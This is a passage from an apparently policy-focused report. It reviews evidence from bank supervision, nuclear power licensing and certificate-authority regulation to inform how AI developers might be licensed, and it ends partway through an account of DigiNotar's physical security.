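Deciding whether to license a new company is harder than making this model's predictions, because the official must look years ahead, where predictions are weaker, and has no past accounts to work with. Correia and colleagues excluded banks less than three years old from their predictions because such banks may fail for different reasons. Their AUC of 0.95 therefore applies to the supervision of established banks and not to the decision to grant a charter.

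Their findings on growth may be more useful for license renewals. Failing banks typically grew by about a third, after inflation, from ten years to three years before they failed. The banks most likely to fail over the following three to five years were those that had grown fastest and those that had shrunk most. A bank that doubles in size is no longer the organization the regulator approved, and the same would be true of an AI developer.

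### Why capital can protect banks without preventing crises

Country-level evidence looks much less favorable to capital. In *Bank Capital Redux*, Jordà, Richter and colleagues (2021) studied the banking systems of 17 advanced economies since 1870 and found no association between higher capital and a lower risk of a banking crisis. Their data cover a far wider range of capital ratios than any modern regulator would consider, since the average fell from about 30% of assets in 1870 to less than 10% after the Second World War.

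In the 2017 version of the paper, Jordà and colleagues reported that, if anything, crises were more likely where capital was higher. Their explanation is that investors and regulators demand more capital from banks that take more risk. They also cite a 2011 analysis by Andrew Haldane, then at the Bank of England, which found that large international banks' capital ratios before the 2008 crisis predicted no better than chance which of them would get into trouble. The best warning sign of a crisis was rapid growth in lending.

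Other studies of individual banks do find that capital ratios predict risk. *Risk and risk-based capital of U.S. bank holding companies* found that both plain and risk-weighted ratios were statistically significant predictors in quarterly data from 1997 to 2010. This doesn't contradict Haldane's result for a few dozen very large banks in one crisis, because a predictor can be statistically significant in a large sample and still rank banks badly.

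A simple model shows why capital protects a bank that holds its other choices fixed. In a review of the evidence, *Bank Failures* (2026), Correia, Luck and Verner describe a bank with cash C, loans L, deposits D and equity E. The bank is insolvent if each dollar of its loans pays back less than

(D − C) / L

which, because the two sides of the balance sheet must match, equals 1 − E/L. With cash of 10, loans of 90, deposits of 92 and equity of 8, the threshold is 82/90, or about 91 cents on the dollar. If the owners double their stake to 16 and deposits fall to 84, the bank can survive until its loans pay back only 82 cents.

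The model also covers runs. If closing the bank would destroy a tenth of the value of its loans, a run can make it fail whenever the loans pay back less than (D − C) / 0.9L per dollar lent. With equity of 8, that threshold is just over 101 cents, so a run could destroy the bank even if every borrower repaid in full. Raising equity to 16 lowers the threshold to about 91 cents.

The model treats loan quality as given, but in practice it varies with capital. Suppose one country's banks make cautious loans and hold 5% capital, while another's finance a property boom and hold 10%. The second country may well have more crises, yet each of its banks would be safer with 15% than with 10%. A study comparing the two countries would mostly measure the difference in lending. The same problem arises in studying hospitals that assign extra nurses to their sickest patients.

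The studies also count different events. A bank can fail because its managers made bad loans to local farmers, with little effect on the rest of the country. Jordà and colleagues counted crises of a whole banking system, which usually follow a lending boom across many banks. The studies still disagree somewhat. Correia and colleagues think their bank-level results imply that better capitalized banks also make waves of failures less likely. Their predictions for individual banks account for about 40% of the variation in the national failure rate.

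Capital has a clearer benefit once a crisis has begun. Jordà and colleagues found in 2017 that five years into a recession that began with a financial crisis, real income per person was about 5 percentage points higher in countries whose banks had started with above-average capital. The published paper attributes the faster recovery to credit flowing again sooner. This mechanism is specific to lenders. An AI developer's capital would do little to speed recovery from a biological attack unless it went to the victims.

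Capital may also be missing when creditors need it. In American bank failures before deposit insurance, receivers recovered an average of 52% of the assets' stated value. The owners' stake would have had to equal almost half of a bank's assets to cover that shortfall. Creditors recovered about 75% of what the banks owed them. A regulator who wants a fund for victims should therefore be wary of treating a company's book value as cash.

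### Why solvency is a poor guide to conduct

A bank's owners are the first to lose money when it fails, so they have strong reasons to prevent failure. A requirement that predicts failure may be little help to a regulator in predicting harms that the owners don't bear. Some misconduct is profitable until someone discovers it.

At Wells Fargo, for example, employees under pressure to meet sales targets opened millions of accounts between 2002 and 2016 without customers' consent or under false pretenses. The bank paid $3 billion in 2020 to settle with federal authorities. For most of the years when this was happening, Wells Fargo was one of the strongest banks in the country, and it came through the 2008 crisis well enough to buy a large rival. A regulator who ranked banks by capital and profit would have seen no sign that it was mistreating its customers.

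OCC examiners recorded the causes of most national bank failures that occurred before deposit insurance. The main causes included fraud, losses and outside economic shocks. Fraud can therefore destroy a bank's capital, but it doesn't follow that a bank with plenty of capital is less likely to commit fraud.

Profit is an even more doubtful guide. Net income is the best single predictor of failure in the modern data, but a bank can raise its net income by cutting its compliance department. If a regulator used similar measures to license AI developers, a company that spent heavily on testing and delayed its releases would look worse than a competitor that did neither.

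The safest conclusion from the capital studies is that more capital makes a given bank less likely to become insolvent and gives its owners more to lose. Whether this makes the owners careful about harming other people depends on how much of that harm they would have to pay for.

### Do strong risk managers help?

Capital gives owners a reason to restrain their managers, but someone inside the company has to know what the managers are doing. Large banks give this job to a chief risk officer. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2012), Ellul and Yerramilli tested whether that officer's standing affects how much risk the bank takes.

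The study covered 72 large American bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks), which together held 78% of the banking system's assets. It used annual reports and other filings to build an index of each company's risk management for every year from 1994 to 2009. A company scored higher if it had an officer in charge of risk across the whole firm, if that officer was important within the organization, and if the board oversaw risk well. The main outcome was "tail risk", the average loss on a company's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year, or about 12 or 13 days.

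Companies that scored well in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk and fewer bad loans in 2007 and 2008, and were more profitable. From 1995 to 2010, a company that strengthened its risk management tended to have lower tail risk the following year. This comparison follows the same company over time, so permanent differences between companies can't explain the result.

Cautious banks may simply choose both safer investments and stronger risk officers. Ellul and Yerramilli tested this by examining what banks did after Russia's 1998 default caused large losses. Banks that had been hit hard didn't strengthen their controls more than others, and they had weaker risk management than other banks over the next eleven years. This suggests that a bank's attitude to risk is fairly fixed, and that its risk officer's standing is partly a sign of that attitude. Further statistical tests suggested that changes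 in a bank's appetite for risk didn't account for the whole link between strong risk officers and safer investments, but Ellul and Yerramilli accept that the effect of risk officers is very hard to separate from that of the bank's attitude to risk.

Regulators need to know which explanation is right. If strong risk officers are mostly a sign that a company is already cautious, regulators could use them to screen applicants, but only until applicants learned to imitate the sign. Ellul and Yerramilli raise the possibility that banks appoint risk managers without real power in order to satisfy supervisors. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required larger bank holding companies to have a risk committee on the board, though most already had one. Such a rule will mostly change the formal structure of the companies that cared least about risk.

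As a sign of a risk manager's power, pay may be harder to fake than a title. Ellul and Yerramilli cite a study of mortgage lenders by Keys and colleagues, who measured that power by the manager's pay as a share of the total for the five best-paid executives. Lenders with more powerful risk managers had fewer mortgage defaults.

Banks with less capital also tended to have stronger risk management, as did those with large derivatives businesses. This is reasonable, since they had more risk to manage. It also means that a regulator who ranked applicants by capital would sometimes order them differently from one who ranked them by their risk officers.

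There is some evidence that banks' practices matter as well as the posts they create. *Risk governance*, a study of American bank holding companies after regulators raised their standards, found that companies whose boards adopted formal limits on how much risk to accept had lower tail risk and better performance. Setting such limits is a process that requires competent people.

### The trouble with expert directors

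The evidence for requiring more financial experts on bank boards is surprisingly bad. The requirement was an obvious remedy after 2008, when many people blamed boards for not understanding finance.

Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014), in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, studied the independent directors of American banks (those who weren't also managers). Banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the crisis. They performed slightly better in the good years and much worse in the crisis. In a 2010 draft by Minton and colleagues, the link between expertise and poor share performance during the crisis was stronger at larger banks.

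German cooperative banks, which are small, local and owned by their members, showed a similar pattern. *Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking* (Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck, 2015) studied 200 of them from 2004 to 2009. Banks with more financial expertise on their supervisory boards took more risk and performed no better. The researchers suspect that business owners on these boards were overconfident.

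Neither study proves that experts cause risk taking, since an ambitious bank may recruit directors who understand complicated products. But the results make sense if expertise helps a board do what it already wants. Shareholders often profit from risk in good times, and a director who understands derivatives is better placed to approve a large derivatives business.

The same could happen with a rule requiring machine learning experts on an AI developer's board. Such directors could ask better questions about a dangerous model, but they could also see more clearly how to beat a competitor to market. A regulator would have to consider what kind of experience they had, because experience in training models is a different qualification from experience in deciding when to stop a project.

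### Britain's Senior Managers Regime

A fit-and-proper test assesses people when they are appointed. In March 2016 Britain went further with the Senior Managers Regime for banks, which it later extended to most of the financial industry. Regulators must approve senior managers in advance, and a written statement sets out the areas each manager is responsible for. If the firm breaks the rules in one of those areas, the regulator can penalize the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Firms must also certify every year that other staff in sensitive jobs are still fit to do them.

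The regime was a response to the difficulty regulators had in holding senior executives responsible after several British banks collapsed in 2008. Decisions had passed through committees, and nobody clearly owned them. The written statements make it harder for executives to claim that a decision was not their responsibility.

In December 2020 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published an evaluation in which the great majority of the firms it surveyed thought the regime had improved behavior. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because the firms were answering their own supervisor and the survey recorded their opinions rather than measuring misconduct. The regime also took effect at every bank at once, so there were no banks outside it to compare against.

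Enforcement has been rare and slow. In April 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer system that malfunctioned, and many couldn't access their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. In 2023, five years after the failure, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to make sure that the supplier was ready. The fine was small by the standards of executive pay. But the regulator could identify exactly who had been responsible for that check, and such a public finding can end a career.

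### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, a California bank that served technology start-ups, failed on March 10, 2023. It would have passed most capital tests, and it had a chief risk officer for most of the time it was getting into trouble.

Silicon Valley Bank's assets grew by 271% between the end of 2018 and the end of 2021, compared with 29% for the banking industry, according to *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, a chapter of the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review. Start-ups had raised large sums from investors and deposited them there. About 94% of the deposits by value were uninsured, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. The bank put much of the money into long-term government-backed bonds, which were very unlikely to default.

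At the end of 2022, its parent company reported common equity tier 1 capital of 12% of risk-weighted assets, compared with an average of 10% for large banks. In their last full assessment of the company, in August 2022, supervisors gave it the highest available rating for capital.

Silicon Valley Bank's reported capital left out large losses on its bonds. The bonds' market value fell when interest rates rose sharply in 2022, but American accounting rules let a bank keep recording a bond at roughly what it paid if it intends to hold the bond until it matures. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) put the unrecorded losses on these bonds at $15.2 billion, while the bank's entire capital was $15.5 billion. Recording the losses would have left $0.3 billion, before any allowance for tax, to support about $209 billion of assets.

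Stricter capital rules would have caught only a little of this. Under the rules in force before 2019, the company would have had to count losses on bonds it was willing to sell, but not the $15.2 billion. Its reported capital would have been $1.9 billion lower, according to the Federal Reserve.

The bank also looked safe by the funding measure that supervisors commonly used for banks of its earlier size, which treated ordinary deposits as stable and large time deposits as risky. The funding measure in Correia and colleagues' model would probably have been misleading in a similar way, since it counts time deposits and wholesale borrowing. The one warning sign the bank did show was rapid growth.

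On March 8, 2023, the company announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on March 10. California's regulator closed the bank that morning.

In 2022, Silicon Valley Bank's managers removed hedges that would have protected it against rising interest rates. When the bank's model showed that it had exceeded its limit for interest rate risk, they changed the model's assumptions about how long deposits would stay. The Federal Reserve found that senior managers' pay depended on short-term earnings and share returns and included no measure of risk. The company had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers.

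*Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, another chapter of the Federal Reserve's review, describes how the chief risk officer left while this was happening. Examiners reviewed the company's governance in early 2022, and both they and the company concluded that the officer lacked the experience for so large an institution. The chief executive said in February that he intended to find a replacement. The officer left in April, and the search lasted until December. In the meantime, a committee of senior risk officers, many of them new to the company, ran risk management.

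Federal rules required a company of its size to have a chief risk officer. Supervisors considered citing the vacancy as a violation but decided against it, because the company was actively looking for someone suitable. Their leniency is understandable, since a rushed appointment might have been worse. But the rule set no deadline for filling the post and no temporary limit on risk while it was empty, so supervisors could do little except wait.

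The vacancy probably didn't cause the failure. The bank's holdings of bonds it intended to keep until maturity grew from $15 billion in 2018 to $98 billion by the end of 2021, while the officer was still in the job. The company would have met a requirement simply to employ a chief risk officer throughout that buildup, and again on the day the bank collapsed.

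## The record in nuclear power: finances, crews and operator licenses

Studies of banks do not settle whether a company with plenty of money is also careful to avoid harming outsiders. Nuclear power offers a more direct test. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews applicants' finances only because a shortage of money might lead to an unsafe plant, and leaves the states to judge whether the plant is a good investment. The NRC has also scored the safety of individual plants, so researchers can check whether financially strong applicants went on to run safer plants.

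### A test that no utility failed

The financial rule dates from 1956. According to historians cited in *Financial Qualifications Review of Applicants for Nuclear Power Plant Construction Permits* (Hendrickson, Mullen and Carr, 1988), the idea came from members of Congress who feared that an applicant without enough money might take shortcuts in construction that made the plant less safe.

An applicant for a construction permit must estimate what the plant and its fuel will cost, identify where the money will come from and submit its financial statements. It passes if it has the money or "reasonable assurance" of obtaining it. Neither the NRC nor its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, adopted formal criteria for that judgment. By 1988 the two agencies had reviewed more than 200 license applications from electric utilities without finding any utility unqualified. The review may still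 have discouraged weak companies from applying.

The most important dispute concerned Seabrook, a two-reactor plant planned by a group of New England utilities. Opponents argued that the lead company, Public Service Company of New Hampshire, couldn't afford it. The financial question alone took six days of testimony from ten expert witnesses. In January 1978 the NRC's commissioners approved the permit. They decided that "reasonable assurance" required a reasonable financing plan, not near certainty that money would never run short. They also ordered their staff to investigate whether applicants' finances were related to safety.

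The utilities had expected the two reactors to cost less than $2 billion. They canceled one, and the other cost about $5 billion. Public Service Company of New Hampshire, which had 70% of its assets in the project, filed for bankruptcy in January 1988. It was the first investor-owned electric utility to do so since the Depression. The reviewers had failed to predict the applicant's finances, which should be easier to predict than its safety.

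The staff finished their investigation in April 1979. Denton (1979), in *Generic Issue of Financial Qualifications*, reported that they had asked the NRC's inspection offices for any case in which a utility had endangered the public to save money. The offices knew of none. But inspectors checked only a sample of the work at each plant, so they could have missed such cases. The staff wanted to keep the financial review as one of several overlapping safeguards, but to exempt utilities from a detailed examination if they had both regulated electricity rates and bonds rated A or better.

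The commissioners went further in 1982 and dropped the review for all electric utilities. Their main reason was that nobody had demonstrated a link between finances and safety. In February 1984 a federal appeals court, in an opinion by Scalia, sent the rule back to the commission. The court reasoned that if finances had no bearing on safety, the review was pointless for every applicant, so the commissioners couldn't use that reason to exempt only utilities.

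The NRC tried again that September, restoring the review for construction permits but continuing to exempt utilities applying to operate a finished plant. State regulators let utilities charge customers enough to cover the reasonable costs of safe operation, but a spate of canceled projects had shown that money for construction was less certain. Wright (1984), a lawyer for the NRC staff, sent the text of the new rule to the parties in a licensing case. In it, the NRC concedes that the original safety rationale seems never to have been clearly set out. The agency adds that a company without money isn't a hazard in itself, because it can stop operating and NRC regulations would require it to.

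Opponents sued again and lost. In *Coalition for the Environment, St. Louis Region v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Bork (1986) held that the law let the NRC decide what financial information it needed and judge utilities as a class. The opponents had objected that a utility might collect money for safety and spend it on something else. Bork answered that the financial review had never covered how a company spent its money. He considered a utility's refusal to spend available money on safety a matter of management integrity, which the NRC would have to address elsewhere in the licensing process.

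The 1984 exemption would be a poor precedent for AI developers, because no state regulator guarantees their income. The argument that an insolvent company can stop operating is also weaker for them, since someone would still have to guard the model weights afterward.

### Did finances predict safety?

Hendrickson and colleagues did the study the commissioners needed. They examined 86 reactors at about 57 sites, built by 43 investor-owned lead applicants, and took five measures of each applicant's finances from the year it received its construction permit: bond rating, interest coverage (income divided by interest payments), debt relative to assets, debt relative to shareholders' equity, and return on equity.

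Hendrickson and colleagues measured safety with scores from a program that the NRC started after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Every 12 to 18 months, NRC staff scored each plant from 1 (best) to 3 (minimally acceptable) in about a dozen areas. The researchers used the average score for operations, maintenance, equipment testing and quality programs from 1979 to 1986. Because lower scores were better, the middle column shows the signs to expect if greater financial strength went with greater safety.

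| Measure when the permit was issued | Sign expected if strong finances meant safety | Actual correlation with safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Bond rating | Negative | 0.05 |
| Interest coverage | Negative | 0.00 |
| Debt relative to assets | Positive | −0.17 |
| Debt relative to equity | Positive | 0.04 |
| Return on equity | Negative | 0.05 |

None of the correlations was statistically significant, and the largest was in the wrong direction. Adjusting for the age, size and type of plant made no difference, and neither did comparing each utility with its peers.

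With only 57 sites, the study was too small to rule out a modest link between finances and safety scores. It had at least an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the true correlation was about 0.36 or higher. If finances had explained a tenth of the variation in safety scores, the study would have had about a one-in-three chance of missing the link.

It also covered only applicants that had passed the review and finished their plants. Most had bonds rated A or better, and none had bonds rated below Ba, which is just under investment grade. The results therefore provide little evidence about what a company in serious financial trouble would do. Hendrickson and colleagues doubted that such a company could borrow enough to build a reactor anyway.

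Another problem is that a utility's finances can change after it gets a permit. Permits came about eight years before a plant loaded its fuel and perhaps 50 years before it closed. In 1965, 89% of the utilities in one sample had bonds in the top two rating grades, but by 1986 only 40% did. The Kewaunee plant in Wisconsin had an excellent safety record, and its owners had unusually little debt in the 1980s, which made a link between low debt and safety look plausible. But their debt had been about average when they got their permit in 1968.

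Two earlier studies avoid this problem by comparing finances and conduct in the same year. One found no significant relation between a utility's financial strength and its spending on operations and maintenance. The other found none between bond ratings or earnings and the number of violations per day of inspection. Neither study measured accidents. A law firm that represented utilities submitted both to the NRC in 1984 to support dropping the review.

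Based on these studies, a regulator has no reason to treat a strong balance sheet at the time of application as evidence that a company will be careful. The studies don't test whether money helps in other ways, such as paying for a safe shutdown. Compensation for nuclear accidents comes from a separate insurance pool.

### Owners without guaranteed customers

From the late 1990s, utilities in many states sold their reactors to merchant owners, which sell electricity at market prices without a regulator's guarantee that they will recover their costs. These owners still had to pass a financial review. According to the NRC's *Financial Information Requirements for Applications To Renew or Extend the Term* (2004), the NRC examines a merchant owner's finances, including five years of projected income and costs, when the owner first applies to operate a plant or takes over a license. It also examines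 an existing owner that loses its status as a regulated utility.

Between those events, NRC staff read the financial press and the company's public filings for signs of trouble, such as layoffs or a growing number of technical problems. They can demand more information at any time. The 2004 rule ended the financial review at license renewal for power reactors because renewal itself did not change a company's finances and five-year projections soon went out of date. An AI regulator could use similar triggers, and a merger or a sudden loss of funding would probably be more informative than the anniversary of a license.

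A dispute over new merchant plants reached the NRC's commissioners in 2013. Investors wouldn't commit money until a project had its license, but the NRC wouldn't grant the license until the applicant showed where the money would come from. The license also had no deadline for starting construction, so a company could pass the financial review and then wait for years while its finances changed.

The commissioners' votes, recorded in the NRC's *Policy Options for Merchant (Non-Electric Utility) Plant Financial Qualifications* (2014), show how little evidence they had. Kristine Svinicki cited a staff finding that nine utility plants had fallen into one of the NRC's categories for poor safety performance since 2000, but no merchant plant had. Allison Macfarlane, who chaired the commission, replied in effect that merchant owners had only recently come under severe financial pressure, and she wanted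 the staff to study whether prolonged pressure led to safety problems. George Apostolakis wrote that he knew of no in-depth study of the question. Hendrickson and colleagues had published their study 26 years earlier, but it covered only utilities.

All five commissioners voted to keep some form of review and to move it closer to construction. An applicant would submit a financing plan and could receive its license on the condition that it prove its finances later. In June 2015 the NRC sought comments on a draft that would also replace "reasonable assurance" with the weaker standard that an applicant "appears to be financially qualified". Brock, an economist at George Washington University, urged the NRC to proceed.

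The NRC's financial rules may have changed again since then. A May 2025 executive order required the NRC to finish an overhaul of its regulations by November 2026, so anyone who wants to reuse the wording of the financial rules should check the current text.

The sales of existing reactors provided a better test than the commissioners' comparison. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), the economist Catherine Hausman compared reactors before and after they passed to merchant owners, using reactors that utilities kept as a comparison group. Her measures included unplanned shutdowns, fires, serious violations and workers' exposure to radiation. Safety didn't deteriorate after the sales, and it improved on some measures. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that the sales raised the reactors' output by about 10%.

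These results make sense because a merchant reactor earns money only while it is running, and many safety problems force it to shut down. The buyers also often ran many reactors and had more experience than the sellers. Frontier AI developers may have the opposite incentive, since a model with a dangerous capability can keep earning money until someone misuses it. Hausman's study suggests that a company can lose a guaranteed income without becoming careless, but only where carelessness quickly reduces its revenue.

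### What Three Mile Island revealed about qualified people

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and one of its reactors began to lose cooling water. The instruments led the operators to believe the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. About half the reactor's core melted, although little radiation escaped.

The operators had licenses from the NRC. A presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny found that the plant's training program met the NRC's standards and that its candidates had scored above the national average on the licensing examinations. The training still hadn't prepared them for this accident. They had practiced on the reactor manufacturer's simulator, which couldn't reproduce it.

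Before the accident, the company's qualifications met the NRC's capacity requirement, but the requirement measured the wrong ability. An AI regulator could make the same mistake by accepting degrees in machine learning as proof that a team can respond to the theft of a model or a dangerous test result.

After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission required plants to have more people on each shift, including an adviser with engineering training. It also required new emergency procedures based on instrument readings, so that operators can respond before they know the cause. Later it required simulators that behave like the operators' own plant. The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants and accredits their training.

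Unplanned automatic shutdowns at American reactors fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to about one in 1990. But the NRC and the industry made so many changes at once that nobody can tell how much of this gain in reliability came from larger crews or better training.

### Minimum crews

The staffing rule, 10 CFR 50.54(m), took its present form in 1983. A site with one operating reactor must have at least two senior operators and two operators on every shift. One of the senior operators must be in the control room at all times, and another licensed person must be at the controls. Sites with several reactors need more people, and the number depends on how many reactors are running and whether they share a control room.

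Filling four posts around the clock takes 672 hours of work a week, or about 17 people working 40 hours each, before any allowance for training, holidays or illness. A rule that sets a minimum number of staff for each shift therefore costs much more than it seems to, and anyone writing one for an AI developer's security team should do this calculation first.

Nuclear plants' operating conditions typically allow a crew to be one person short for up to two hours when someone unexpectedly fails to arrive, provided managers act immediately to fill the gap. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had no comparable limit when the bank went eight months without a chief risk officer.

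The minimum numbers of licensed people on a shift are based on engineering judgment about what a crew must do in an emergency. This is reasonable, since someone has to watch the instruments while others follow procedures and call for help. But every plant had to meet the minimum, so no one has been able to compare accident rates at similar plants with three and four licensed people on a shift.

A full crew can also fail to do its job. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the Philadelphia Electric Company to shut its Peach Bottom plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. The rule on crew size couldn't have prevented this. It also didn't stop plants from filling shifts with exhausted people, so in 2008 the NRC adopted binding limits on working hours, including a maximum of 16 hours in any 24 and 72 in any seven days.

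### Licenses for individual operators

Under Part 55 of the NRC's regulations, an operator's license covers one person at a particular plant. Candidates must pass a medical examination, a written examination and an operating test. In a simulator, examiners introduce faults and watch how candidates diagnose them, follow procedures and communicate with the rest of the crew.

An operator's license lasts six years, during which the operator must take an operating test every year and a written examination at least every two years. To stay on active duty, an operator must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts each quarter. An operator who falls short must work at least 40 hours under supervision before returning.

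These rules make it hard for a company to count people who have the right title but no longer do the work. The evidence that the rules prevent accidents is mostly indirect. Three Mile Island showed that unprepared operators could get licenses by passing a weak examination, but not that operators who pass a better one have fewer accidents, and there is no unlicensed group to compare them with.

The NRC was more cautious about formal education. In the 1980s it considered requiring senior operators to have a college degree, but in 1989 it chose to encourage degrees instead. Critics had argued that a requirement would block the promotion of experienced operators and drive some of them out. A degree requirement for AI safety staff would have a similar drawback, especially because much of the field's expertise is newer than the relevant degrees.

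### Organization and safety culture

Peach Bottom's problem was how managers ran the plant, and researchers have tried to measure such problems directly. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the Relationship Between Safety Culture and Safety Performance in U.S. Nuclear Power Operations*, used a survey of almost 2,900 employees at 63 sites. It covered topics such as managers' commitment to safety and whether employees felt able to raise concerns. Sites where employees gave more positive answers tended to have better safety records in the same year, but there was weaker evidence that the answers predicted the next year's record.

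Employees may also have given worse answers because their plant had just had trouble. With 63 sites, a correlation of about 0.25 is statistically significant, though it explains only 6% of the variation between sites. A survey like this could help a regulator decide where to look more closely, but it would be a poor reason to refuse a license. If licenses depended on the answers, managers would press employees for favorable ones.

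Alfred Marcus (1988) studied how plants responded when the NRC pressed them to set up independent safety review groups after Three Mile Island. Plants with poor safety records tended to follow the instructions exactly, and their records stayed poor. Plants with good records adapted the idea to their organizations and continued to do well. The good plants may have had better managers, so the study doesn't prove that flexibility caused their success. But it suggests that a regulator can force a badly run company to create a safety team without making its plants much safer. Britain makes organizational capability a condition of every nuclear site license, but its inspectors face the same difficulty.

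Safety scores can miss serious problems too. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC had considered the plant a good performer. Such mistakes in the regulator's ratings carry over to studies that use them to measure safety, including the one by Hendrickson and colleagues.

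### Replacing a fixed number with an analysis

The minimum crew in 50.54(m) is based on a large reactor that needs prompt action from its operators. Some newer designs are smaller and can cool themselves for long periods without human help. The NRC's Part 53, an alternative set of licensing rules completed in March 2026, lets applicants propose their own crew if they show by analysis that its size and qualifications are sufficient to keep the plant safe.

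NuScale, an American company, designed a plant with up to 12 small reactors controlled from one room, an arrangement that the standard staffing table doesn't cover. It first planned for six licensed operators per shift, then tested smaller crews in a simulator, giving them difficult combinations of faults and measuring their workload and whether they finished essential tasks in time. In 2021 the NRC accepted a crew of three.

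This approach suits AI better than a fixed headcount, which software could soon make obsolete. A developer could propose twelve security staff instead of forty and show that they can detect a simulated theft of model weights overnight. But the regulator's staff would need to be able to choose realistic emergencies and recognize when a test makes a crew look more capable than it is. NuScale's engineers could derive their scenarios from the physics of the reactor and decades of operating experience. AI developers have a much shorter record to draw on, so a crew could pass every known scenario and still face an emergency that nobody thought to simulate.

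## The record among identity and certificate providers: money, premises, vetted staff and audits

Companies that vouch for identities online resemble AI developers more closely than reactor operators do. They are software businesses, attackers want to misuse what they hold, and their failures mostly hurt people who have no contract with them. Governments have licensed them since the 1990s based on their money, staff and premises. Their mistakes are unusually visible because nearly every new website certificate now goes into a public log.

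### How one failure reaches strangers

An identity provider vouches for who a person, company or website is. A certificate authority is an identity provider that issues the digital certificates that browsers use to recognize websites.

When someone opens Gmail, Google's server sends the browser a certificate. It contains the site's name and a public key, a number the browser uses to set up an encrypted connection with whoever holds the matching private key. A certificate authority has signed the certificate with its own private key, and the browser accepts the certificate if that authority is on its list of trusted authorities.

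In general, any authority on the list can sign a certificate for any website, so Google can be harmed if a company it has never dealt with signs a false certificate for its site. An attacker who has that certificate and can divert a victim's traffic can pose as Google and read everything the victim sends to the site.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had 57 certificate authorities in its program in February 2019, according to Serrano, Hadan and Camp in *A complete study of P.K.I. (PKI's Known Incidents)*. If each had an independent 1% chance of a serious breach in a given year, the chance of at least one that year would be 1 − 0.99^57, or about 44%. Users depend on whichever authority has the worst security, and few of them could name it. An authority's customers are website owners, and it profits by selling as many certificates as possible, so it bears little of the harm from careless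 checks.

### Conditions in four legal systems

| Law | Money | Staff | Premises and systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, eIDAS Regulation, Article 24 | Sufficient funds or liability insurance; national law sets any amount | Expertise, reliability, experience and qualifications | Trustworthy systems protected against modification |
| India, Certifying Authorities Rules, 2000 | Paid-up capital of 50 million rupees, net worth of 500 million and a bank guarantee of 5 million | Qualifications, expertise and manpower | A guarded site with biometric access |
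| Utah, Digital Signature Act, 1995 | Working capital and a guaranty, with the details left to a state agency | Knowledge of the rules and no convictions for fraud | The right to use a trustworthy system |
| Australia, Digital ID Act, 2024 | Insurance if the regulator orders it; no fixed amount | A fit-and-proper test | A protective security capability, which assessors check |

The EU's conditions apply to "qualified" providers, whose electronic signatures can have the same legal force as handwritten ones. *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), known as eIDAS, leaves the amount of money required to national law. Spain requires insurance of at least €1.5 million, plus €500,000 for each additional type of qualified service. Germany requires cover of €250,000 for each damaging event. Amendments in 2024 kept the conditions on money and staff and added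 procedural duties, including reporting serious security breaches within 24 hours.

India sets the most specific financial requirements. Under the Government of India's *The Information Technology (Certifying Authorities) Rules, 2000* (2000), a company needs paid-up capital (money its shareholders have put in) worth about $1.1 million at the time and a net worth of about $11 million to get a license. A new company can count its majority shareholders' net worth instead, but the rules then restrict those shareholders from selling their shares. Companies must also provide a bank guarantee, intended to pay for compensation and for closing or transferring the business. The guarantee was originally 50 million rupees, but the Government of India's *Information Technology (Certifying Authorities) (Amendment) Rules, 2003* (2003) cut it by 90%. Government bodies can also hold licenses and are exempt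 from these financial conditions.

Utah's law was the first of its kind, and its license was optional, as FindLaw explains. The guaranty was a bond or letter of credit from which people with claims against the authority could collect. The Utah Legislature's *S.B. 76* required the agency setting the amount to consider the burden on licensed authorities. In return, a licensed authority got limited liability. Keith (1996) objected in a mailing-list post that the law capped the authority's liability at a fixed amount while exposing consumers to unlimited losses. A guaranty that also caps liability gives victims some money but gives owners less reason to be careful. Few companies got licensed, and Utah repealed the law effective May 2006, according to the National Notary Association's *UT Senate Bill 20* (2006).

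Australian accreditation is voluntary too, but Gilbert + Tobin's *Digital ID Act 2024* notes that accredited companies face civil penalties if they break the rules. The Australian Government's *Explanatory Statement* (2024) describes penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into the company's systems, along with fraud assessments and an annual review. This is a sensible way to test capacity in practice, but the scheme began only in late 2024 and has little record to judge.

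### DigiNotar's guarded room

DigiNotar, a Dutch company founded in 1998, had several forms of official approval. It had been registered with the Dutch telecommunications regulator as a qualified issuer since November 2003, according to ACM's *Beslissing op bezwaar beeindiging registratie Diginotar*. The Dutch government used its certificates for official services. PricewaterhouseCoopers' *Certificate* confirmed that DigiNotar's management system met the European standards ETSI TS 101 456 and TS 102 042. The EU directive then in force required qualified issuers to have expert staff, trustworthy systems and sufficient funds, much as eIDAS does now.

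The company's main servers were well protected against burglars. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) describes an inner room that staff entered with a hand scan and a PIN, after passing through an outer room secured by interlocking doors and electronic cards. Staff needed a smartcard and another PIN to activate the private keys that signed certificates.

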